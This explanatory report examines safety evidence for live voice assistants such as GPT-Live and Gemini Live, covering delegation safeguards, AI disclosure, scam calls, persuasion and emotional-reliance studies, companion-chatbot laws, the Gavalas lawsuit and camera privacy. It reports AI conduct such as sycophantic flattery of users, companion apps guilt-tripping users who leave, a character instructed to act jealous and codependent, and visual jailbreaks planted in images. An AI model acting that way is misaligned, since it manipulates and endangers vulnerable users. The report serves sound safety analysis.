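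GPT-Live's red teamers tried distorted audio, but OpenAI doesn't report those results separately. A direct test would be fairly simple because OpenAI already has a set of unsafe requests in synthetic speech. It could play each one clean, with noise, with an echo and with an interruption, then compare how often the model responds safely.

### Which safeguards delegated work inherits

When a voice model delegates a question to a stronger model, the answer reflects the stronger model's safety training. For biological and chemical topics, OpenAI says that ChatGPT Voice also inherits that model's other safeguards. Automated monitors can also end the call or make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it. Delegated cybersecurity work gets the stronger model's safeguards too. The voice models can't run code and have few tools of their own, which limits what they could do in a cyberattack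 without delegating.

These safeguards apply only to the requests that GPT-Live delegates to the stronger model. If GPT-Live treats the question about the tablets as simple, it will answer by itself, and the stronger model's training won't affect the reply.

Information can also get lost in both directions. A company that runs its own background model has to build each request from transcripts, so that model receives the woman's words without her unsteady voice. On the way back, GPT-Live may change the wording, because OpenAI trained it to paraphrase the results it reads out. It might turn the stronger model's "Don't take any more until a pharmacist has checked both medicines" into "It's worth checking with a pharmacist," which is friendlier but drops the instruction to stop.

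OpenAI's two main safety assessments of GPT-Live cover different systems.

| Assessment | Voice model alone | Voice model with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for harmful content | Not published | Published |
| Severe risks under the Preparedness Framework | Judged to be below "High" | No separate judgment, since delegated work relies on the stronger model's safeguards |

Each choice makes sense individually, but readers get no content scores for the voice model alone, so they cannot tell how safe GPT-Live is when it answers without help. They also get no severe-risk judgment of the two models together, so they cannot tell whether a dangerous request still triggers the stronger model's safeguards after passing through a spoken conversation. The risk from this second gap is probably small in ChatGPT, because the dangerous capabilities remain in a model that has its own safeguards.

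The gap matters more for companies that use GPT-Live through OpenAI's developer interface (API), because they can delegate to any model or service they run. If that model has weak safeguards, GPT-Live's answers are less safe too. OpenAI also lets background models use tools such as web search, a command line and control of a computer. In July it promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. That promise may not cover these tools, since they belong to the background model, and OpenAI doesn't mention a reassessment in its September announcement.

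Stopping the assistant's speech doesn't stop work it has already handed to a background model. Suppose a caller asks a pharmacy's voice agent for an early refill. A check flags the request, and the agent breaks off and says it can't help. If the background model has already started the order, the pharmacy may still send the tablets. OpenAI therefore tells builders to record the request as blocked and to check that record before any tool runs. If a safety check fails or takes too long, the action should stay blocked.

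### When another company builds the assistant

The pharmacy would share responsibility for the agent with the company that supplies the model. OpenAI says in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) that classifiers run during Realtime API sessions and can halt conversations that break its rules on harmful content. These classifiers enforce OpenAI's general rules but not the pharmacy's own. For example, an agent that tells a caller to double a dose might not break OpenAI's rules on harmful content, although the pharmacy would never allow it.

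The pharmacy therefore needs its own checks. OpenAI suggests having a small, fast model read the transcript as it arrives, but its sample code for the turn-based interface only looks for a single forbidden name. Matching words is fast, but a rule against the phrase "double the dose" would miss "take two instead of one."

A company that uses GPT-Live may not get all of ChatGPT's protections. OpenAI's developer guides describe how to detect a problem, block an action and redirect the conversation, but the company's own software has to do this. The guides don't mention ChatGPT's spoken safety messages or crisis helplines, so the company should plan to supply its own.

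In a long call, the model can lose track of what a caller said earlier. GPT-Live can hold 128,000 tokens of conversation in its working memory. When a call fills more than 90% of that, OpenAI starts a fresh copy of the model with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, including a summary of older messages if one is ready. If a caller said early on that she wanted to die, that statement might be missing from the history the new copy receives. OpenAI advises builders to store important facts in their own software.

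OpenAI also recommends that builders test first with synthetic speech, then with recordings of real people, and finally with simulated callers who interrupt and change their requests. For safety checks, it recommends testing false alarms, slow checks, and alarms that go off while the assistant is speaking or a tool is running. OpenAI has published no results from such tests for the live checks in ChatGPT.

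Google has published less detail. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for an earlier live model, lists six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent. One is medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, which would include wrong advice about the tablets. But Google describes no checks that run during a call, and it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and mitigations. A company building on the live model couldn't tell from that model's card which problems Google would catch and which the company had to catch itself.

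### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

OpenAI requires builders to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. It often isn't obvious on the phone, where the caller hears a natural voice and sees no screen. EU law imposes a similar duty on providers, as the European Commission's guidelines explain.

Telling the model to make the announcement doesn't guarantee that the caller will hear it as written. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may reword an opening greeting, add to it or say nothing. The software's confirmation that it accepted an instruction doesn't mean the caller heard anything. When the exact wording matters, OpenAI advises playing a recording and controlling the model's audio while the recording plays.

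In OpenAI's sample greeting, the model introduces itself as "the support assistant," which could equally describe a person. A developer who copied the greeting unchanged would leave many callers unsure whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

### Tools, phone calls and scams

An agent that can act may do harm even if everything it says is acceptable. When Google tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on spoken requests for travel bookings that require several linked steps, the model scored 90.8%, up from its predecessor's 71.5%, but still failed about one task in eleven. Google ran this test with the model's reasoning set to high. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, Google's guide for developers, lists the default as "minimal", which keeps delays short. On a separate test of spoken reasoning, the model scored 95.9% on the high setting and 70.5% on the minimal one. A builder who keeps the default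 may therefore get a less reliable agent than the booking score suggests.

The main defense is to keep important decisions out of the voice model's control. OpenAI lets builders require a person's approval before a tool runs. The person can also approve a tool for the rest of the session, which removes the check from later uses. In one of OpenAI's examples, the voice agent passes a refund request to a separate agent on the company's server. A caller who persuades the voice agent to grant a refund would still need the second agent's approval.

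Phone access extends the risk to people who never chose to use an assistant. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Reveals Its Most Advanced AI Speech Model Ever*, reported that OpenAI had connected its Realtime API to phone networks. GPT-Live can now make and receive calls. Its voice layer costs $0.05 a minute, so a thousand five-minute calls would cost $250, plus charges for the phone service and the background model. This low price makes automated calls affordable for fraudsters as well as for pharmacies reminding patients about prescriptions.

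OpenAI bans the use of its services for spam and deception, but detecting a scam from one conversation is hard. A bank's fraud department and a fraudster may both say that they have noticed a suspicious payment and need to confirm some details. A classifier that checks for harmful language can't determine which of them is calling. Scams are easier to detect from patterns across an account, such as hundreds of calls in which the agent claims to represent different banks. OpenAI says it uses the same monitoring and enforcement for GPT-Live as for its text models, but the GPT-Live system card doesn't report how many scams this has stopped.

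Watermarks can also help people identify AI-generated speech after a call. In an update to its launch announcement, OpenAI says that supported audio from GPT-Live in ChatGPT and the API has carried Google's SynthID watermark since 31 July 2026. Anyone with a recording of a suspicious call can check it with OpenAI's public verification tool. OpenAI gives no detection rate for recordings of phone calls, where compression and line noise could damage the watermark, so a negative result wouldn't prove that the caller was human.

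## Emotional reliance and persuasion

Some harms build up over weeks of conversations in which no sentence breaks a rule, so a live filter that blocks harmful sentences won't catch them. Suppose a woman asks the assistant about her tablets, gets a kind answer, and calls again the next evening because she liked being listened to. A month later, she may turn to the assistant before she turns to her sister (attachment), and she may have adopted its opinion of her doctor (persuasion). If the company has instructed the assistant to make her feel guilty about hanging up, that is manipulation. Each of these can happen without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

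Attachment isn't harmful in itself. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance neutrally, as how much people turn to an AI for emotional support and help managing their feelings. It uses "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy, and it treats the resulting harm separately. OpenAI's tests of "emotional reliance" concern the unhealthy kind. They score the model's replies, so they don't measure how users are doing.

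Most evidence of manipulation comes from companion apps, which offer a friend or partner instead of a general assistant. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and made affection depend on how much the user invested. One companion kept asking a woman to reassure him of her love. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt, and these tactics increased engagement. Showing that developers intended this would also require evidence about them, such as their instructions to the model, because a model could have learned clingy responses to goodbyes from romantic fiction.

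### What OpenAI observed and measured in 2024

During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users speaking as if they had formed a bond with the model, for example by saying "This is our last day together." It did not report how many such remarks it found. OpenAI considered them benign but wanted to know how they might develop over longer periods. It thought that a human-sounding voice could lead people to trust wrong answers, and that an assistant that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. It also worried that people, who can interrupt ChatGPT whenever they like, might carry the habit into conversations with each other.

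To measure persuasion, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races about their hypothetical party preferences. Some participants listened to a recorded clip of GPT-4o or a human, and others talked with one or the other. OpenAI surveyed them again a week later.

| Source of persuasion | Effect immediately | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
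| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Audio clip by a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |

The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. After a week, both the AI and human effects had nearly disappeared, so the fading is weak evidence about AI in particular. The debriefing can't have caused the fading, because OpenAI debriefed participants only after the second survey. OpenAI didn't publish margins of error, and the one-week figures may not differ from zero.

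On this basis, OpenAI rated the voice mode "low" risk for persuasion. It rated text marginally "medium", but the two ratings used different measures, so they don't show that speech persuades less than text. The text study compared GPT-4o with articles by professional writers and measured opinions on issues such as abortion and immigration.

In 2024, persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It is not among the three that OpenAI considered for GPT-Live, and the GPT-Live card contains no persuasion results. GPT-Live is more fluent than the 2024 model and can draw on a much stronger model, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

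### Newer research on persuasion

AI models have since become much better at persuading people in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI models moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn large bonuses.

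Most of that advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models provided. The debaters took 95 seconds to type a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models' lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

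Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech, but their explanation gives a reason to expect assistants to be less persuasive in speech than in text. At 150 words a minute, an assistant needs almost two minutes to say 294 words, and a human opponent can talk just as fast. This fits OpenAI's finding that people were more persuasive than GPT-4o by voice. But speech is still about four times as fast as the debaters' typing, so a talking assistant could make far more claims than the slowed-down models did.

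Estimates of how long the effects last vary widely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a typed conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When OpenAI tested voice conversations with GPT-4o, only 14% of the effect remained after a week, though the questions and instructions differed. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect of one conversation is small, but people talk to an assistant many times, and no study described here has measured whether the effects accumulate.

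*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on spoken persuasion, in which GPT-4o was not instructed to persuade. British participants talked with the model for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views instead. The model wrote text that a speech synthesizer read aloud, and participants could interrupt it. All 616 participants rated their opinion from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far") before and after.

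Compared with the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model was told to hold that view, and 0.38 points the other way when it was told to hold the opposite view. With no assigned view, the model still moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". A developer could therefore influence opinions by voice without intending to, because its model leans one way. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and had no follow-up.

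Frantzi and colleagues also had a second AI model assess the conversations without an assigned view, and it labeled 98% of them as ones where GPT-4o flattered the user or avoided challenging them. Participants whom GPT-4o treated this way felt more in agreement with it and rated it more persuasive, but their opinions didn't change more. User satisfaction is therefore a bad way to detect influence.

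Two related experiments found similar effects. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a language model was also more persuasive than control conversations in audio, though the study had only 24 participants, who could read a transcript as they talked. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose among books, a fifth of which were sponsored. In the weakest condition 22% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would give, and in the strongest 61% did. A shopping assistant that steers customers this way on a seller's orders would be manipulating them if it hid the purpose.

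### The four-week trial

The best evidence on voice and attachment is a randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a professional "neutral" voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Both voices ran on Advanced Voice Mode.

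The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group after adjusting for the time people spent with the chatbot. Negative numbers mean the voice group did better.

| Measure | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
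| Minutes of use per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness | baseline | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | baseline | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | baseline | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Replies showing empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |

Voice users did slightly better than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, which contradicts the common assumption that a more human-sounding assistant is more addictive. But people in the engaging-voice group spent about 42% more time with ChatGPT than those in the text group, and people who spent more time were lonelier, saw others less and depended more on the chatbot. Adjusting for time therefore leaves out one of the main ways a pleasant voice could do harm. A developer deciding whether to make its assistant more engaging needs to know the total effect, including any effect of the extra time.

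The advantages of voice also shrank with heavier use. Among people who talked longer each day, the neutral voice was associated with less human contact and more problematic use than text was. Making an assistant colder may not make it safer, since Fang and colleagues found that the neutral voice more often failed to offer support.

The researchers assigned the three versions at random but not the amount of use, so loneliness may lead people to talk to ChatGPT more as well as result from it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial and reports that people with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was more strongly correlated with a later decline in social contact (−0.22), but that explains only about 5% of the differences between people.

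The trial has several weaknesses that limit its conclusions. It had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness could be due to the season. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 39% finished, and those who left may have had different experiences. Fang and colleagues describe the voice groups as restricted to voice, but Phang and colleagues write that the platform also let participants in those groups type, which would make the comparison less clear. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to an assistant all evening.

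The engaging voice ignored users' boundaries, for example by missing that someone needed space, in 14.2% of messages, compared with 3.2% in text, according to an automated classifier. Fang and colleagues suspect that the voice model was cutting people off before they had finished a thought, which would be an issue of conversation design more than warmth. GPT-Live's full-duplex design might reduce this problem, but nobody has repeated the trial with it.

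### How people used voice outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also used automated classifiers to check more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of these signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. They were slightly more common in the old cascaded pipeline than in Advanced Voice Mode, so the realism of a speech-to-speech model can't be the main reason for the difference between voice and text.

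In the randomized trial, voice users did not clearly show more emotional signs than other participants. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. It therefore makes sense to look for vulnerable users among people who choose voice, even if voice itself doesn't make them vulnerable.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, most users' conversations rarely showed any given sign of emotional use, but for a few users, more than half of their conversations did. In a survey with 4,076 responses, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and heavy users were slightly more likely to. An average over all users could therefore hide problems in a small group. The analysis covered only English conversations and used transcripts instead of audio.

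In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of all weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The same share of the 150 million people who use features such as Voice and Dictation each week would be about 225,000 people. The true number could be higher, because emotional use is more common in voice, or lower, because many of those people only dictate.

### Later trials

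*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social lives. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. This is a reason not to treat frequent use as addiction. However, people assigned to a companion may differ from those who seek one out, and the participants typed rather than spoke.

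*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another four-week trial, in which researchers controlled the model's behavior more precisely. They adjusted its internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, on a five-step scale. They also varied the topic and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The effects depended on the strength of the setting and the length of exposure. A developer could use the same method to test how much warmth is too much in a voice model.

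*Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, reports less encouraging results. Sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This supports the worry that assistants replace human company, but without random assignment, some other change in people's lives could explain both the AI companionship and the lower well-being.

### GPT-Live's emotional reliance scores

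Emotional reliance is the one category in which GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on prompts from real users.

| Emotional reliance | AVM | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

If the scores are pass rates, the failure rate on real prompts rose from 12% with the old model to 18% with GPT-Live-1, while on synthetic prompts it fell from 28% to 9%. The results can differ because, as OpenAI warns, real conversations are longer and more ambiguous than the synthetic prompts it writes from its policies.

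Emotional reliance is especially likely to show this gap between synthetic and real conversations. A synthetic user might say, "You're the only one I need, so I've stopped seeing my friends," and a well-trained model will recognize the problem. A real user might ask for the tenth time that week whether the assistant missed her. Each reply could be kind and reasonable, and the risk would come from the repeated exchanges. Training on clear cases could therefore improve the synthetic score without helping much in real conversations.

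OpenAI calls the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 slight and not statistically significant. A standard test can put a limit on the unpublished number of prompts. If each model answered n independent prompts, the difference between two pass rates p₁ and p₂ is significant at the usual 5% level when

|p₁ − p₂| > 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 0.88 and 0.82, the difference becomes significant at

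n = 1.96² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.06² ≈ 270

OpenAI's statement holds only if the company tested each model on fewer than about 270 independent prompts. Because OpenAI rounds the scores, the limit could be anywhere from about 200 to 390. It would probably be lower if both models answered the same prompts and OpenAI compared their scores prompt by prompt.

A set that small could easily miss a real decline. With 200 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 13-point decline to a 1-point improvement. OpenAI would have needed about 550 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point drop. The non-significant result therefore leaves open whether anything changed.

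The drop may also matter more than its size suggests, because the prompts OpenAI chose favor the new model. A larger set of prompts drawn from ordinary conversations would show whether it does, and OpenAI has the recordings to build one.

### Design choices that may affect attachment

Developers decide how an assistant sounds, how it listens and what character it plays. The trial by Fang and colleagues provides evidence about how it sounds. Participants chose to spend the most time with the engaging voice. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the largest group had that voice and a free choice of topic. The researchers also randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Participants whose assistant had a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

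GPT-Live's "mhmm" gives the impression that someone is paying attention. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research in which feeling "heard" explained much of how AI companions reduced loneliness. The sound could therefore both comfort people and make them more attached. OpenAI could test this in a trial that compares GPT-Live with and without these sounds while keeping the answers the same.

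Google's Live API has offered Affective Dialog, a feature that lets a model respond to the emotion in a user's voice. Google Cloud includes it in a model released in December 2025 and due to be withdrawn on 13 December 2026. Google Cloud describes the feature as a way to have more nuanced conversations and reports no measurements of attachment. Responding to emotion could help the woman in the kitchen if the assistant slows down and treats her distress as serious, but it could do harm if the assistant mirrors a user's despair or excitement. Billa's results suggest that models may also misread the emotion.

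Companion characters go furthest in encouraging emotional reliance. In July 2025, xAI added several to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious, animated anime-style woman who speaks with users. Ani has an affection score and behaves more intimately with users who raise it. According to press reports that summer, the character's instructions told the model to act as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship. Attachment may be a side effect of using a general assistant, but here the developer made it the goal. The reported instructions to act jealous are also evidence of intent, which interviews with users can't provide.

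### The case for voice companionship

Many lonely people have no better company when they want to talk. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites a study in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It also notes that a companion is always available and doesn't get tired, which could matter to someone with anxiety or depression late at night. Voice makes these benefits available to people who find typing hard because of poor sight, arthritis or limited literacy.

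Fang and colleagues' results partly support this case. At equal amounts of use, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, and people who began with high emotional dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that social relationships with AI might benefit lonely people.

The evidence is stronger for short-term relief than for lasting benefit, and a person who feels better after a call may have less reason to phone a friend. But banning warmth altogether would take something valuable from people who use it well. A more reasonable aim is an assistant that comforts people, doesn't discourage their other relationships, and doesn't protest when they end the call. Developers could easily test how an assistant responds to people leaving by having simulated users say goodbye and scoring the replies.

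### Safeguards

OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Someone whose phone is in a pocket won't see an on-screen reminder, so a voice assistant would need to say it aloud at a natural pause. OpenAI hasn't published results on whether the reminders change how long people talk or how they feel.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off voice, set quiet hours and turn off memory. The last two settings address late-night use and an assistant that remembers past conversations, both plausible sources of dependence. But these controls protect only teenagers with linked accounts. Fang and colleagues' trial included only adults, and the older participants were more likely to end up emotionally dependent.

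Crisis responses, such as spoken safety messages and helplines, depend on detecting a dangerous moment, but emotional reliance often involves no such moment. For example, a user who tells the assistant every night that it understands her better than her husband does may never mention self-harm. A better signal of reliance would combine the length and frequency of calls with their content over several weeks, but the developer would have to keep monitoring very private conversations.

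Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and could encourage contact with other people. Encouraging contact is sensible, but the emotional distance needs testing, because the neutral voice in their study was associated with worse outcomes among heavy users, and a lonely person may experience sudden coldness as rejection.

### Companion-chatbot laws

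California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for handling suicidal statements, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

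The law exempts customer-service bots and stand-alone smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir emotions. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live are less clearly exempt because they run on phones and can remember earlier conversations. Ani easily fits the definition of a "companion", but whether a general assistant does is still debatable.

Reminders every three hours fit poorly with the evidence on reliance. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day and would probably never have heard one. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours, for adults as well as minors. Both laws base repeat reminders on the length of a single session, although dependence can grow through short daily calls.

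Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. An app that makes users feel guilty for leaving might break this rule, but a regulator would have to prove that the harm was significant.

### The lawsuit over Gemini Live

The clearest court case about voice use concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026 for wrongful death and product liability. According to the complaint, as Fortune (2026) reports, Gavalas talked to a voice version of Gemini as his "AI wife," came to believe it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and went to the area in tactical gear.

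Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that the man's family says Gemini's tone shifted after he began using Gemini Live. The Decoder links the escalation to Affective Dialog, but also reports that he upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if the account is accurate, the timing alone can't separate the effect of the voice from the effects of a different model or his declining health.

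Google expressed condolences and said that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. A spokesperson said that Gemini had repeatedly told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to crisis hotlines several times, according to VCPost's *Google Sued After AI Chatbot Allegedly Encouraged Florida Man's Death* (2026). If both sides are right about the facts, the case shows a limit of two common safeguards, AI disclosure and crisis referrals. A person can still believe that an AI loves him after hearing the disclosure that laws require.

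IBTimes UK reports that the family wants the court to order stronger measures, including automatic shutdown when a conversation contains self-harm content, a ban on romantic "soulmate" framing, a block on invented stories about real places, and human review in a crisis. Unlike a shutdown, the ban on romantic framing addresses the relationship itself and could take effect weeks before a crisis.

Other lawsuits over chatbots and mental health involve products used mainly in text. In January 2026, Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI settled several suits by families whose children had died or suffered psychological harm. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to a second report in Fortune (2026). These settlements ended the cases without a ruling on whether the design caused the harm, so courts have yet to decide how much responsibility a developer bears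 for users' attachment to its assistant.

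## Live cameras, shared screens and animated faces

If the woman in the kitchen points her phone's camera at the box, the assistant could read the label and tell whether she is holding antibiotics or sleeping pills, which it can't learn from her words or her voice. But the same pictures may show an envelope with her address, the crying child's face and the view from the window.

### What a camera or a shared screen exposes

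People can easily reveal their location by accident. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that people were using OpenAI's o3 model to work out where photos had been taken. OpenAI replied that this ability could help in emergencies, and that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information. Live video can give a model more clues than a single photo. Someone who films a one-minute walk down a street sends Google's live models about 60 images, and a street sign missing from one may appear in the next.

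A shared screen may reveal a bank balance or a message that a friend meant only for the user. The user can close those windows first but can't predict which notifications will appear. On phones, screen sharing in ChatGPT's Advanced mode can continue while the user moves between apps. OpenAI's *Using voice* describes a narrower option in the Mac app. The user turns on a setting called Screen context and says "Take a look at this" to share the window in front, so they choose which window to share and when.

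Attackers can also target the assistant through text on a screen. Bronsdon's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers* lists visual jailbreaks among the risks OpenAI found in its first model that could interpret images. These attacks use a picture containing instructions meant to override the model's training, and a web page could contain them just as easily. The risk is more serious when an assistant can act. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, users of the newer Live mode must approve certain plugin actions with on-screen controls. ChatGPT doesn't accept spoken approval for these actions, so a voice from the television can't approve a purchase.

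OpenAI keeps video clips from Advanced conversations for 30 days and trains on them only if the user opts in. Deleting the chat normally deletes its clips within another 30 days. These controls are reasonable for the user, but a visitor who appears in the video cannot use them and may not know the clip exists.

Live video also shortens the time between advice and action. Someone repairing a lamp may cut a wire seconds after hearing which one to cut, and a blind user may have no way to check the assistant's description. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat* (2025) reports on eight blind or visually impaired people who used ChatGPT's live video in unfamiliar places, indoors and outdoors. The assistant worked well for static scenes but didn't give the running descriptions they needed when things were moving. It also misjudged distances, invented details and tended to agree with the user.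 Eight people are too few to estimate error rates, but these errors are serious for someone who is walking.

### Refusing to name faces

OpenAI's main safeguard for faces, training the model to refuse to identify people, dates from the September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. The company tested the model on photos of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who stood in for private individuals. After training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify the people shown, and its accuracy at naming them fell to 0%.

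This result is more informative than GPT-4o's 0.98 for refusing to identify voices because it includes an accuracy figure. If accuracy is zero, the few requests that got past the refusal didn't produce correct names. OpenAI published no accuracy figure for voices, and He and colleagues got some correct names from GPT-4o.

The refusal disadvantages blind people. OpenAI had tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, an app that helps them understand their surroundings, and users wanted to know what the people they met looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves. Be My Eyes also warned its users not to rely on the AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The prescription warning, which would apply to the woman's tablets, made sense for a 2023 model, but users have little reason to remember it when a live assistant reads labels fluently.

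Live video also lets an assistant learn to recognize individuals who aren't famous. In *OpenAI: Voice mode FAQ*, Willison describes showing ChatGPT some chickens on live video and telling it their names, after which it could identify each bird later in the conversation. An assistant that did the same with people could help a blind host keep track of guests, but it could also help someone follow a stranger through a crowd. A rule against naming people from their faces might not prevent this, because the user would have supplied the label.

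### What OpenAI and Google tested

Testers could give GPT-4o video input in the last of its four red-teaming phases, and the subjects they covered across all four included location and the identification of people. But OpenAI gives no scores for video in the system card and doesn't say how many conversations used a camera. It writes in a footnote that it evaluated text and vision and found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards.

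The footnote is weak evidence about live video, even if it is accurate about still images. The GPT-4V card dealt with still images, and the sentence OpenAI footnoted mentions only text and images as the existing forms of input. A model could be no riskier than GPT-4V when given a photo but still give dangerous advice about a moving car.

OpenAI added live video and screen sharing to Advanced Voice Mode four months after the card (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds live video and screen sharing to Advanced Voice Mode*), but it doesn't appear to have published new safety tests with them. GPT-Live has no live video, and every test reported in its card uses speech or transcripts of speech. It does accept photos, so the woman could attach a picture of the box, but no published score covers a question asked that way. In July, OpenAI promised to add video to GPT-Live "soon", but it hasn't yet done so. If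 it doesn't before Advanced Voice Mode retires on 11 December 2026, ChatGPT will lose its live camera after two years.

Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has a similar gap. It lists video as an input and real-time video conversation as an intended use, but all three benchmarks it reports test audio. The card also gives no safety scores and relies on the Gemini 3 Pro card for mitigations. Gemini 3 Pro isn't a live model, so its card is a poor place to look for problems such as a warning that comes too late. Google lists the newer Gemini 3.8 Live under "Gemini 3.8 Audio" in its index of model cards, even though Gemini Live users can share a camera with it.

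Developers don't need special permission to build on the older model. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Request allowlist access for gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, Erick_Gtz asked for access to build an assistant that watches a user's screen or camera and talks about what it sees. The reply was that the model required no allowlist. Easy access helps people building aids for blind users, but it leaves bystanders dependent on each developer's choices about what to record and keep.

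### Dangers that develop over time

Tests on still images can miss a danger that exists only in a sequence. Suppose the camera shows the woman taking two tablets, then doing so three more times over the next hour. Any single picture looks like someone taking a normal dose. The assistant has to remember the earlier pictures, add up the tablets, and speak before the total becomes dangerous.

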